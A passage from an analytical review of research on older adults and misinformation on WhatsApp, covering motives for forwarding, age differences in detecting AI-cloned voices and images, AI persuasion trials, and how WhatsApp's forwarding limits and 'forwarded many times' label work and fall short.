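Web tracking records visits to sites, so it misses advice sent by relatives. The best evidence on that comes from interviews. In *Sharing Is Caring Even When It's Wrong*, Wang, Xu and Wu held focus groups and interviews with 79 people in China about why older adults share false health information. The reasons included family ties, a sense of social responsibility, and the wish to gain respect, return a favour or start a conversation. On this account, an older man who forwards his daughter a warning about a medicine is partly showing that he is thinking of her, whether or not the warning is true.

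Faris Ibrahim, a 28-year-old in Washington, told PBS that his mother forwards messages to the family's Sudanese WhatsApp group every day. Some have pictured vegetables that supposedly cure cancer, and the family now calls such messages "WhatsApp news". Ibrahim thinks the habit is common among older people in diaspora communities because the information comes from people they love. The Los Angeles Times op-ed suggests that such ties may matter more with age because people lose acquaintances late in life. It also disputes the idea that loneliness drives the sharing, because loneliness peaks in the late twenties and mid-fifties as well as the late eighties.

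Everyday greetings probably keep the habit of forwarding going. Chauchard and Garimella, in *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India*, coded around 40,000 images from local party groups and found that the largest share was entertainment or "phatic" content, which people send to keep in touch rather than to inform. Someone who forwards a sunrise picture every morning may forward an alarming medical clip out of the same habit. This link is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

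The interviews reveal people's motives but not how common those motives are. They also don't show that only older people share out of care, since young people send things to their families out of affection too. Still, care explains the sharing of a health rumour in a private group better than partisanship does, and the interviews suggest that an AI-made message has to look useful to a relative but need not be especially convincing.

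### Groups of strangers

*Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation in messaging apps* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) used two nationally representative surveys to compare kinds of WhatsApp group in Brazil. Belonging to groups whose members have no ties to one another was associated with more exposure to misinformation, more belief in it and more sharing of it, both accidental and deliberate. Members of these groups were also more likely to correct others and to be corrected. These associations held after controlling for a range of other factors. They are some evidence against the idea that false messages spread mainly through family affection, since in that case Brazilians who talk a lot in family groups should report more of them.

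Discussing current affairs in groups of family and close friends and chatting often one-to-one were each associated with only a few of these outcomes. People who posted often on WhatsApp scored higher on all of them, which the researchers take as a sign that a hyperactive minority does much of the spreading.

The surveys cannot show whether groups of strangers expose members to false claims or whether people who already like such claims join them. Partisanship could produce either pattern, because one reason to join a group of strangers is to support a candidate. *Explaining beliefs in electoral misinformation in the 2022 Brazilian election*, which followed voters over two waves of interviews, also found that politics was one predictor of belief in false claims about the election.

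In self-reports, people can report seeing or sharing a false message only if they noticed that it was false. Someone is more likely to object to a false message in a political group full of strangers than in a family group, where a relative's false cancer remedy may pass without comment, so nobody will mention it to an interviewer. The surveys may therefore underestimate how many false messages circulate among relatives.

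A false message can also take both routes. A cloned voice is far easier to get into a group of strangers than into a family chat, but one member of the group can then forward it to relatives, who receive it from someone they trust. If that is the usual path, the main concern is the person who belongs to both groups, who may be the 70-year-old or her nephew. Kalogeropoulos and Rossini's abstract reports no result by age, so it does not show whether older Brazilians join groups of strangers more or less often than others.

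### No count by age inside encrypted chats

No published study appears to have measured how the forwarding of false messages in encrypted chats varies with age. The 2016 results come from Facebook and Twitter, Lyons's from web browsing and headline ratings, and Ramos and Van Boven's from what people said they would post. Studies of WhatsApp either ask people to recall what they shared or collect messages from samples with few older people. All 16 people Feng, Song and colleagues (2022) interviewed about misinformation in private WhatsApp groups had encountered it, but all were students at American universities.

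The public-platform results may not apply to messaging apps, since many older Brazilians send messages but do not use social networks. Those who stay off Facebook may well be less interested in politics than those who post there. If so, partisanship would matter less in their chats and family habits would matter more. This is a guess, and the opposite is possible.

Donated data could settle this question. In a 2025 lecture for the research institute I2SC, Garimella described a donation programme, covering thousands of users in India and Brazil, that examines both problematic content and the profiles of the people who spread it. The lecture's abstract identifies caste-based groups as places where misinformation was common but does not mention age. A breakdown by age would need many more older donors than most such projects have had, because researchers know the donors' ages but not those of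 the other hundred members of each group. If 6 to 10% of donors share false messages, the same proportion as the Americans who visited a dubious news site, a sample of 75 donors, like the Colombian one, would contain between four and eight such people of all ages.

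## Whether people recognise AI voices and video, and whether AI arguments move them

To test whether people can recognise AI voices, researchers have mostly played them recordings and told them that some are fake. People probably notice fewer fakes in daily life, when they aren't listening for them. For example, someone who forwards a heart specialist's recorded warning out of concern for a friend may never ask whether the voice is real.

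### A listening game, in 2021 and 2026

For *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) built an online game. Players hear a clip in English, which they can replay as often as they like, and press "Fake" or "Authentic". The game then shows the correct answer and a machine detector's guess. On average, half the clips are genuine. The fakes come more often from speech systems that have fooled players before. Each system has a weight of 1 − *a*/1.03, where *a* is the share of its fakes that players have caught so far, so a system that players catch half the time comes up about 13 times as often as one they catch 99% of the time. Players therefore score lower than they would on a random selection of fakes.

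*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 game in which 472 people judged whether 14,912 clips were real or fake. The 2021 fakes came from 13 systems. The new game used 138, including commercial services, and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so players in 2026 mistook more than a third of them for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before, but have become more suspicious of all recordings.

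That conclusion does not quite follow from the numbers. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake, and their accuracy on fakes would have risen. On the measure of discernment that Ramos and Van Boven applied to headlines, calculated here from the averages, players fell from about 1.2 to about 0.9. Had they stayed at 1.2, they would have identified about 80% of fakes with the same rate of false alarms on real speech. They did lean slightly more towards answering "fake" in 2026, but most of the change came from their being worse at telling real and synthetic speech apart.

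The genuine clips had also changed. They all came from one research collection in 2021, but from three in 2026. One of the three, In-The-Wild, probably has rougher recordings, which may sound fake even to people who are no more suspicious than before.

Whether people recognise a real voice as human also depends on the fakes they hear alongside it. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 human voices to two groups of 50 people on the same day. The group that heard them mixed with AI voices that imitated nobody in particular called the human voices human 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the group that heard them mixed with voice clones. Neither the recordings nor public attitudes had changed to produce this 19-point gap, so better fakes alone could explain the smaller drop in the listening game.

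### False alarms, and the machine that did better

False alarms matter in a family chat because most recordings there are genuine. Suppose that one voice note in a hundred were fake, roughly the share that Chauchard and Garimella estimated for AI images in Uttar Pradesh in 2024. A listener who matched the 2026 averages and judged 1,000 notes would catch seven of the ten fakes and dismiss about 355 of the 990 real ones. People are probably much more trusting outside a test. Still, a campaign that only made people more suspicious would lead them to dismiss many genuine messages for each fake they avoided. Müller and Choong recommend that such campaigns also address excessive scepticism.

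The machine detector in the game was right 95.5% of the time in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026. If its 2026 accuracy were the same on real and fake clips, it would catch about nine of the ten fakes among those 1,000 notes and wrongly flag about 54 real ones. It would do far better than a person but still raise about six false alarms for every fake it caught.

The detector's accuracy also fell below 94.5% on some systems, although the paper's abstract reports that figure "across all conditions". It was 83.7% on systems that generate speech piece by piece, the way a language model generates text, and 84.7% on another recent design. Müller and Choong describe the training data only as a mix of public and internal recordings, so it may have included speech from some of the 138 systems, and they note that detectors often fail on systems missing from their training data. Judging a compressed voice note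 on a phone is probably harder still.

People had trouble with some of the same fakes. Players caught about three quarters of fakes from two common types of system, but only 65.9% of those from the piece-by-piece generators and 61.3% of those from commercial services. The stable average for fakes is therefore a little misleading. The hardest fakes to catch came from commercial services, which a person with no technical skill would use to clone a heart specialist.

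### Listeners over 60

Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend in accuracy with age, whereas in 2021 accuracy had declined steadily among older players. Their plot of accuracy by age covers only ages 18 to 49, and they acknowledge that the game attracted mostly younger players. The finding may well be right for people under 50, but it provides no evidence about 70-year-olds.

Two studies that recruited older people found that they did worse than younger people. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025), Americans in their twenties and thirties and others aged 53 to 79 listened to single sentences spoken by people or by Google's WaveNet voices. In all three experiments, the older group mistook synthetic voices for human ones more often, but was about as good as the younger group at recognising real people. In the largest experiment, with 75 younger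 and 86 older listeners, the groups differed by about one standard deviation in their ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart, which means that roughly five in six younger listeners did better than the typical older listener.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 North Americans, about a fifth of them aged 65 or over, on images, audio, silent video and video with sound. They asked people to go through the items at the speed they would scroll a news feed, and did not tell them how many were fake or whether they had answered correctly. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, and 53.7% on audio. Older people did worse on every type of media, and accuracy fell most steeply with age where there was sound. Age was a weak predictor, though, accounting for about 4% of the differences between participants, so many older people must have done better than many younger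 ones.

Cooke and colleagues suspect that failing hearing and eyesight explain the decline. For voices, Herrmann and Cui's results mostly count against this. They removed sound above about 4,000 hertz from some clips, because older people typically lose high frequencies first. This should have brought young listeners down to the older group's level if they had been relying on those frequencies, but the gap remained. Filtering also made listeners slightly less likely to mistake a synthetic voice for a human one, which suggests that a phone's small speaker may do less to disguise a fake than one would expect. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfakes and hearing ability, found that hard-of-hearing participants did as well as hearing ones on fakes that involved only the sound, with accuracy of about 90%.

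A better predictor was how well people could recognise emotion from tone of voice. Herrmann and Cui asked listeners to identify anger, fear or happiness in neutral phrases such as "Say the word back", and those who did this well were also better at detecting synthetic speech. The link held in both age groups after allowing for hearing and experience with voice assistants, but it did not explain the whole age gap. The researchers also excluded hearing-aid users, so the people with the worst hearing are missing. If the difficulty lies in judging rhythm and intonation, turning up the volume is unlikely to help much.

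The WaveNet voices in these experiments also come from older technology and are easier to detect than current clones. Lavan and colleagues made clones with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, from about four minutes of each person's speech. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be chance. When the team repeated the test with all the voices in one set, the figures were 70% and 72%. The listeners were 18 to 65, with an average age in the late thirties. Where people of that age are close to guessing, older listeners cannot do much worse, so the age gap in voice tests may close because younger listeners do almost as badly.

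The researchers removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, both cloned and human, and rejected human recordings with reading mistakes. Removing the breaths may have made the real voices sound less real. Voice notes contain breaths, which could make a genuine note easier to recognise, though a forger can add breaths too.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested something closer to fraud. They had people and AI voices read the same scam-call scripts, including "um" and pauses. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, and most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. There were too few listeners and voices to support a firm figure, and the reasons listeners gave are more informative than the score. They relied on hesitations and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but both the human and AI recordings had those.

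### Faces and video

Studies disagree much more about pictures and video than about voices. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed people one portrait at a time and asked whether it was real. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reported a study by the psychologist Natalie Ebner and her colleagues, which tested people on faces and on short videos of someone talking. Vrijdag (2026), in a Leiden University thesis, tested older Dutch speakers with a game that taught them to recognise AI images and video.

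| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | 1,276 North Americans, about a fifth aged 65 or over | Images | 49.4% |
| | | Silent video | 50.7% |
| | | Video with sound | 54.5% |
| Ebner and colleagues, in Science News | About 2,200 people | Faces | About 50% |
| | About 1,900 people | Short videos of a speaker | 63% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 | Portraits | 85.2% |
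| Vrijdag | 30 people aged 60 to 85 | Images and video, mixed | 61% |

Kim and Kim's participants scored about 36 points higher on images than Cooke and colleagues' participants did, although the portraits came from newer generators. The difference is probably due to the material and the setting. Kim and Kim had ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 describe a real photograph and then make a new portrait from the description. Two thirds of the participants who used phones said they had relied on a "painting-like" look, and people who relied on skin texture did better than others. A forger who wanted a convincing picture would discard any that looked painted. The participants had also found the test through friends and online communities, did four practice rounds with the answers shown, and looked at one face at a time, while Cooke and colleagues' participants scrolled through 96 pictures. Kim and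 Kim say their high score does not show that people have improved.

Kim and Kim's findings on age are harder to dismiss, because all ages saw the same kind of portraits. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age among people using phones and about 0.2 points among people using computers. At those rates, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points below a 25-year-old on a phone and about 9 points below on a computer. People chose their own device, so the groups may differ in other ways, and few older people took the test on a computer. But most WhatsApp users look at pictures on a phone, where the decline was steeper. Among people in their sixties on phones, women scored 16 points below men. Women also reported less confidence in their ability to spot AI images, which explained part of the difference. Kim and Kim tested no one older than 69, so these rates may not hold for people of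 80.

The decline with age was also steeper for ChatGPT-4o's portraits, which were harder to identify, than for Imagen 3's. One would expect the opposite if the age gap closed as fakes improved. For voices, the gap may vanish because clones leave even young listeners almost no audible cues. These portraits still contained visible cues, and older people missed more of them.

Vrijdag's 30 participants, all aged 60 or over, scored 12.2 out of 20. Because the sample was small and there was no younger group, this is only a hint that older people can do better than chance after some teaching. There is still little research on this age group. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026), which compares older adults with children, opens by noting that few researchers have asked whether older people can reliably tell AI images from real ones.

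*Through the eyes of seniors* (Huang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 people aged 55 and over to keep a diary for three weeks about how they identified deepfake videos. They considered the source, endorsement by others, the content, and how the video looked or sounded. They usually combined several of these strategies, and used more combinations as the weeks went on, though keeping a diary about deepfakes would make anyone more alert. The study did not measure whether the strategies worked. Tests of whether people can spot a fake by sight or hearing cover only one of the four. Forwarding interferes with two of the others, because it replaces the original source with a relative, whose message looks like an endorsement.

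### Whether an AI argument changes minds

A person can recognise that a voice is synthetic and still take its advice, since ordinary advertisements and videos also use AI narration. Lavan and colleagues had participants rate each voice's trustworthiness before telling them that some were AI-made. AI voices that did not imitate a particular person scored 57.9 out of 100, compared with 53.8 for human voices. Listeners later took these AI voices for human only 41% of the time, so sounding artificial evidently did not make them sound dishonest.

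*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion trial, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A model's effect is the difference between these participants' average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points, and GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5.

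For a forwarded message, the more relevant condition is only reading a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. With one model, conversation moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than reading did, and with the other, 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that reading alone moved opinion by about 7 points, which is a lot for one short text about politics. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

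Smaller trials had already found that AI-written messages can persuade people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues found that these messages shifted Americans' views on policies such as a carbon tax about as much as messages written by ordinary people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor holding a conversation added much to a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little, less than half a point. But they found a larger benefit from conversation, and their much larger sample gives that result more weight.

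The models persuaded people by supplying facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on evidence worked better than any other instruction, including telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, but it made the best models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use information and 78% when given other instructions. False claims did not seem to help in themselves, since one model that was told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

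A persuasive message in a family chat can mislead without containing an obvious lie. It might make ten claims about blood-pressure tablets, eight of them true, and the true ones would help make the others believable. A fact-checker would have to check each claim separately. The person making the message also doesn't need a large company's model, which might refuse to write it. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, of a kind that many people could run on a laptop, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9.

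Hackenburg and colleagues' main results combine adults of all ages, so they do not show whether a 75-year-old shifts more or less than a 25-year-old. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, which probably leaves out many older people who use the internet for little besides messaging. Ramos and Van Boven found stronger partisan bias among older people in Brazil and the United States. This bias might make their political views harder to change and easier to reinforce, but nobody has established that for AI messages.

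### When the clip comes from a relative

None of these experiments used a trusted sender in a private chat. Most tests warn people that fakes are present, and in the listening game half the clips were fake. Players also heard the right answer after each round, which helped. Their accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. Someone who receives a fake voice note from a trusted contact gets no warning and rarely learns afterwards that they were wrong. These differences probably lead the tests to overstate how many fakes people would catch in private chats.

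Knowing the speaker should help an older user when a clip imitates a relative. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven people rated their own and their friend's real and cloned voices, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy than the recordings, while friends rated them as less trustworthy or about the same. The closer a clone was to the person's real voice, the higher friends rated it. An earlier study also suggests that familiarity helps. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), listeners identified fakes of a professor's voice 37% of the time. A group of his own students seems to have done better, though they may also have been more motivated and had better hearing.

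A clone of a grandson's voice is therefore harder to pass off as real than a clone of the heart specialist's. The aunt has heard the specialist only on television, if at all, and people are easily fooled about the identity of a voice they barely know. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard a real recording next to a clone of the same person, and the typical listener judged them to be the same speaker 83% of the time. When the recordings came from two different people with similar voices, listeners judged them to be the same speaker only about 11% of the time.

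Familiarity may also weaken as a defence with age, though the evidence is slight. *VoiceMorph* (2025) found that when people's own voices were gradually blended with another, older participants accepted more blending before they stopped recognising themselves. The result only just reached statistical significance, and a recording of one's own voice is an unusual test of familiarity. Familiarity also makes people more vulnerable once a clone is good enough. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* argues that people are more inclined to trust and comply with a voice that sounds familiar.

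The results of the persuasion trials apply only partly to forwarded clips. Recipients cannot converse with a clip, so its effect should be closer to that of the 200-word text than to that of the conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to read the text, whereas many people in a busy group chat would not listen to a whole clip. A message from a nephew, however, comes with his implied approval, which no message in the trials had, and a cousin may forward it again the next day. People may also hold weaker opinions about a tablet than about immigration, and so be easier to persuade. We cannot tell from the trials which of these differences matters most.

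A fraudster who messages an older person directly is closer to the condition in which AI was most persuasive, because he can use a model to reply, supply details and answer her doubts for as long as she keeps writing. But changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from getting her to send money. She can also call her grandson on the number she has always used, an option none of the participants had.

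## WhatsApp's forwarding limits and its "forwarded many times" label

WhatsApp's best-known measures against false messages limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once and label messages that have already passed through many chats. Both depend only on how a message has travelled, so a voice clone, a clumsy rumour and a genuine hospital warning all get the same treatment. This is useful if people over 60 struggle to hear that a voice is synthetic, because nobody has to recognise the fake, but it also slows down good advice as much as bad.

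### From 256 chats to one

Before July 2018, users could forward a message to as many as 256 chats, and the copies carried no label, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp changed this after a series of lynchings in India that reports linked to rumours in WhatsApp groups. It tested a limit of five chats in India and 20 elsewhere. After six months, WhatsApp (2018) updated its announcement to say the test had significantly reduced forwarding and the limit of five would apply to everyone. DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) dates the worldwide change to January 2019.

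In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, WhatsApp tightened its limits further, allowing users to forward a message labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. Several hoaxes had gone viral on the app by then, including one that linked the outbreak to 5G phone networks (MacRumors, 2020). WhatsApp said the new limit was a way to keep the app personal and that users found the amount of forwarding overwhelming.

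In 2022, WhatsApp added another restriction that lets users send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app, reported the change as it reached iPhones. According to the technology site Guiding Tech, a user can send a new message to five chats at once, all of which can be groups. If the message has already been forwarded once, the user can still choose five chats, but only one can be a group. Once it carries the "forwarded many times" label, the user can choose only one chat.

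All of these limits apply to a single act of forwarding. A user who wants to reach 30 groups can repeat the process 30 times, so the rules make mass forwarding tedious without preventing it.

### How a phone counts forwards

Because WhatsApp's servers cannot read messages, users' phones count the forwards. According to WABetaInfo, each message contains a hidden counter that the app increases whenever someone forwards it.

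In the invented case of the heart specialist, the nephew sends the voice note as his own message, so the counter starts at zero. When his aunt forwards it to her former colleagues, her phone sets the counter to one and encrypts it together with the recording. If a colleague forwards it, the colleague's phone sets the counter to two. When the counter reaches five, the recipient's phone shows a double arrow with the words "forwarded many times" and lets its owner forward the message to only one chat at a time. The counter doesn't record who sent the message previously or who created it.

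*WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting donated data, found that every message labeled "forwarded many times" in data from India and Brazil had the same stored number, 127. The number therefore does not seem to distinguish a message on its fifth forward from one on its five-hundredth. Only about 1% of the messages had that value.

The counter tracks how many times a message has been forwarded in sequence, not how many people have received it. WhatsApp's help page *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* says that the label appears when a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats. If a campaigner posts a recording in one large group and 200 members each forward it to five other chats, it reaches a thousand more chats without getting the label, because each copy has been forwarded only once. But a joke passed from one person to the next gets the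 label after reaching seven people, including its writer.

Liu and colleagues estimated that false messages labelled "forwarded many times" in Uttar Pradesh travelled just under five rounds from group to group. This was the least certain estimate in their study, but if it is roughly right, WhatsApp's strictest limit, which allows forwarding to only one chat at a time, starts to apply at about the point where most messages stop spreading anyway. However, they may stop there because of the limit.

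### Larger groups undo much of the limit

Since each chat can be a group, one act of forwarding can reach at most the number of chats allowed multiplied by the maximum group size. WhatsApp has lowered the limit on chats and raised the limit on group size. Groups could have 256 members from 2016, 512 from May 2022 and 1,024 from that October, according to The Star's *WhatsApp raises group chat member limit to 1,024* (2022). Moon (2026) reported an increase to 1,500 on 20 November 2026, in *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members*. WhatsApp is introducing this increase in phases, so not every user has it yet, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Group Chat Limit Increased From 1,024 To 1,500 Members* (2026).

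| Period | Chats at once | Largest group | Most people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 to January 2019, outside India | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| From January 2019 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| From October 2022 | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| From November 2026 | 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |

When WhatsApp raised the maximum group size to 1,024, five forwards could reach as many people as 20 could in 2018, which cancelled the effect of cutting the forwarding limit from 20 chats to five. Groups can now have 1,500 members, so five forwards can reach almost 50% more people than that. Users can forward a message labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat, but that chat can include 1,500 people, more than the 1,280 that five forwards could reach in 2019.

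The last two rows apply only to new messages. The 2022 rule limits an already forwarded message to one group and four individuals, or 1,504 people. Most groups are also far smaller than the maximum. The groups Liu and colleagues studied had a median of 104 members, so five of them would hold about 520 people, some of whom would belong to more than one. A higher maximum makes little difference to a family group of 30. It matters more for political and community chats among strangers, which Kalogeropoulos and Rossini associated with more exposure to misinformation in Brazil.

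### A simulated message on a real network

WhatsApp has never published an experiment on its limits, so the most detailed evidence comes from a computer model. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) mapped real groups and simulated a message spreading through them. They joined public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. The Indian network was by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users.

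The model comes from the study of epidemics. Each user is susceptible (the message has not reached them), exposed (it has appeared in one of their groups) or infected (they have passed it on). The simulation starts with one infected user chosen at random. At each step, exposed users have some chance of becoming infected and forwarding the message to their other groups, up to a fixed limit, which exposes everyone in those groups. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups, and varied the chance of sharing from 0.1% to 100%.

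The message could reach the whole network in about 60 steps whatever the limit was. Lower limits delayed it, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. The results section gives a factor of about ten, while the conclusion gives a delay of up to a hundred times compared with the original limit of 256. The limits could not prevent highly contagious messages from spreading rapidly.

The basic model assumes that nobody ever loses interest, so a message that keeps finding new people to share it will eventually reach everyone on a connected network, whether the limit is five or 256. This makes the finding that limits do not stop a message less informative. To address this, Melo and colleagues reran the model with messages that expire, keeping the limit at five. Messages that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users, and those that lasted 150 steps reached nearly all of them.

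The delay matters more when a message goes out of date quickly. In the real groups, 80% of images disappeared within two days. The researchers used the timing of real posts to convert their steps into minutes. In one version of this conversion, the message reached 60% of Indian users in the first 200 minutes, though the Indian groups also contained more automated, spam-like posting than the others. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of the users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%. A delay of a few days could defeat a false report that a polling station has closed. It would do much less against a heart specialist's false advice about tablets, which would be just as persuasive two months later, though the delay may still give fact-checkers time to respond.

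The model also shows, though the researchers do not discuss it, that a limit of five restricts people who belong to many groups but makes no difference to someone who belongs to three. Some users in the Indian data had joined more than 300. Restricting people in many groups seems sensible, since Kalogeropoulos and Rossini concluded that a hyperactive minority does much of the spreading in Brazil. But the limits neither inconvenience nor stop an aunt who forwards one recording to a single group of former colleagues.

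Melo and colleagues studied only public political groups, before WhatsApp introduced the one-chat limit. Nobody appears to have repeated their simulation with that limit, or with groups of 1,500. They also suggested that WhatsApp temporarily restrict suspicious users and block forwarding of a suspicious item after many people have seen it but before they have shared it. Blocking a particular recording requires recognising it, which WhatsApp's servers cannot do.

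### What WhatsApp's own figures leave out

In its April 2020 announcement, WhatsApp said its earlier limits had reduced total message forwards by 25% worldwide. Some weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, the company said highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to Infopackets' *WhatsApp Claims Fake News Success*.

These are large changes for such a small inconvenience, and they are good evidence that limits alter how people use the app. But neither figure measures what the messages contained. For example, if 100 messages a day had the label before the change and 20 of them were false, the proportion that a fact-checker found in Uttar Pradesh, a 70% fall would leave 30 messages. Six of those would be false if false and harmless messages declined equally. But all 20 false messages would remain if only the people who sent jokes and prayers gave up, while the people who spread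 false claims went to the extra trouble.

The cause of the decline is uncertain too. Infopackets points out that the double arrow may have made people more sceptical, or the limit may have made forwarding too much effort. There was no comparison group of users without the limit, and people's habits were changing quickly in the spring of 2020. The announcement also does not explain how the company collected its totals. If the counter travels inside the encrypted message, as WABetaInfo describes, the servers cannot read it, so the totals presumably come from statistics that the phones send back. Such totals reveal very little about any one user.

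The limits also restricted people who forwarded harmless messages. WhatsApp acknowledged that users forward helpful information, funny videos and prayers they find meaningful. Older relatives who forward greetings to keep in touch face the same limits as campaigners.

### Why the count starts again

WhatsApp counts forwards of a message, not of the recording inside it, so the count starts again whenever someone saves the file and sends it as a new message, as the nephew did. People may do this because it is easier than searching for the original chat, and most are not trying to evade anything.

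In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of the limits and label in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups that discussed Brazilian politics. They concluded that users can easily share media beyond the limits. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% did not have the label.

That 59% probably does not measure evasion. Two copies of the same video can have different forwarding counts simply because one passed along a chain of six chats and the other along a chain of two. A missing label may therefore mean that someone re-uploaded the file, or only that this copy passed through fewer chats. Either way, the same clip can arrive with a double arrow in one group and without it in another, and a recipient who has learned to distrust the arrow may take its absence as reassurance.

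Every new version of a recording starts with a forwarding count of zero, and AI makes new versions much easier to produce. If each one passes through only two or three chats, none of them gets the label, even if the claim reaches as many people as a viral message. The forwarding limits then have little effect, since no single message needs to travel far. The harder task for the forger may be getting each recording into a first group.

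Paid campaigns can also spread messages without forwarding. Before Brazil's 2018 election, the magazine *Época* reported that paid activists and supporters of Jair Bolsonaro might have used illegally acquired lists of phone numbers to send false news in bulk. The fact-checker Tai Nalon, quoted by Poynter (2019), wrote that they may also have used foreign phone chips to get round WhatsApp's spam restrictions. Messages sent directly to thousands of numbers have no forwarding history, so WhatsApp has to look for them through metadata, such as one account writing to an unusual number of strangers.

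No study has measured how often AI-made messages escape the label. Chauchard and Garimella found that AI images in Uttar Pradesh were less likely than other images to be highly forwarded, which they attributed to viewers' distrust and campaigners' lack of interest. Many slightly different images, each with a short forwarding history, would produce the same pattern. Deliberate evasion probably explains little of the pattern, since most of the AI images they found were greetings and devotional pictures. The same measurement would be harder to interpret today.

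### What people think the label means

The label is supposed to make up for some of these gaps. According to the Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), Meta intends the "forwarded" tags to tell people that a message's source is unknown and to make them reconsider whether it is accurate. The project, based at Loughborough University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to find out whether messaging app users understand the tags this way.

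The survey reminded respondents of the labels "Forwarded" and "Forwarded many times" and asked what they indicated a message might contain. Only about 10% of messaging users understood them as Meta intends, as a warning. About half did not recall seeing the labels, did not know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misreading was that the labels mark viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Around 10% took them as a sign that the content was accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant.

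Older messaging users and people with less formal education were less likely to be familiar with the labels or to know how to interpret them. Younger people were more likely to misinterpret them. These results are compatible because people who have never noticed a label cannot misunderstand it. The project's summary does not define "older" or give the size of the difference, but lower awareness among older users is a poor sign for a measure meant to protect them.

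People who strongly trusted what they saw on messaging apps were also more likely to misinterpret the labels, as were those who often took part in larger groups of friends or workmates. Frequent users were less likely to think the labels meant a message was trustworthy, but still tended to associate them with popular content and jokes.

Those frequent users were arguably right. In Uttar Pradesh, the fact-checker classed about 57% of the messages labelled "forwarded many times" as normal and only about 20% as misinformation. The British proportions may be different, but people who associate the double arrow with jokes may simply be describing the labelled messages they have received. When WhatsApp announced the limit of one chat, it said the arrows show that a message did not originate with a close contact. Someone could understand this and still not treat the label as a warning about accuracy.

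The Everyday Misinformation Project proposes five principles for better warnings. The first is that a warning should state clearly that a message may contain misinformation, rather than only describe its history, as "forwarded many times" does. The second is that warnings should add friction by making people stop and reflect before they continue, since they may overlook a small grey tag. Platforms should also publicise what the warnings are for, and design them around the social norms and relationships that shape private chats. Finally, technical features should be combined with efforts that help people deal with misinformation together, including the delicate matter of correcting a relative.

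The Uttar Pradesh figures show a problem with the first proposal. If WhatsApp replaced "forwarded many times" with "may be false" and changed nothing else, about four in five of the warnings there would appear on messages that the fact-checker had not classed as misinformation. People would learn either to ignore the warning or to distrust genuine messages, much as players of the listening game mistook real voices for fakes. A more accurate label, which nobody seems to have tested, might be "WhatsApp does not know who made this". It is true of every forwarded message and does not accuse the sender of anything.

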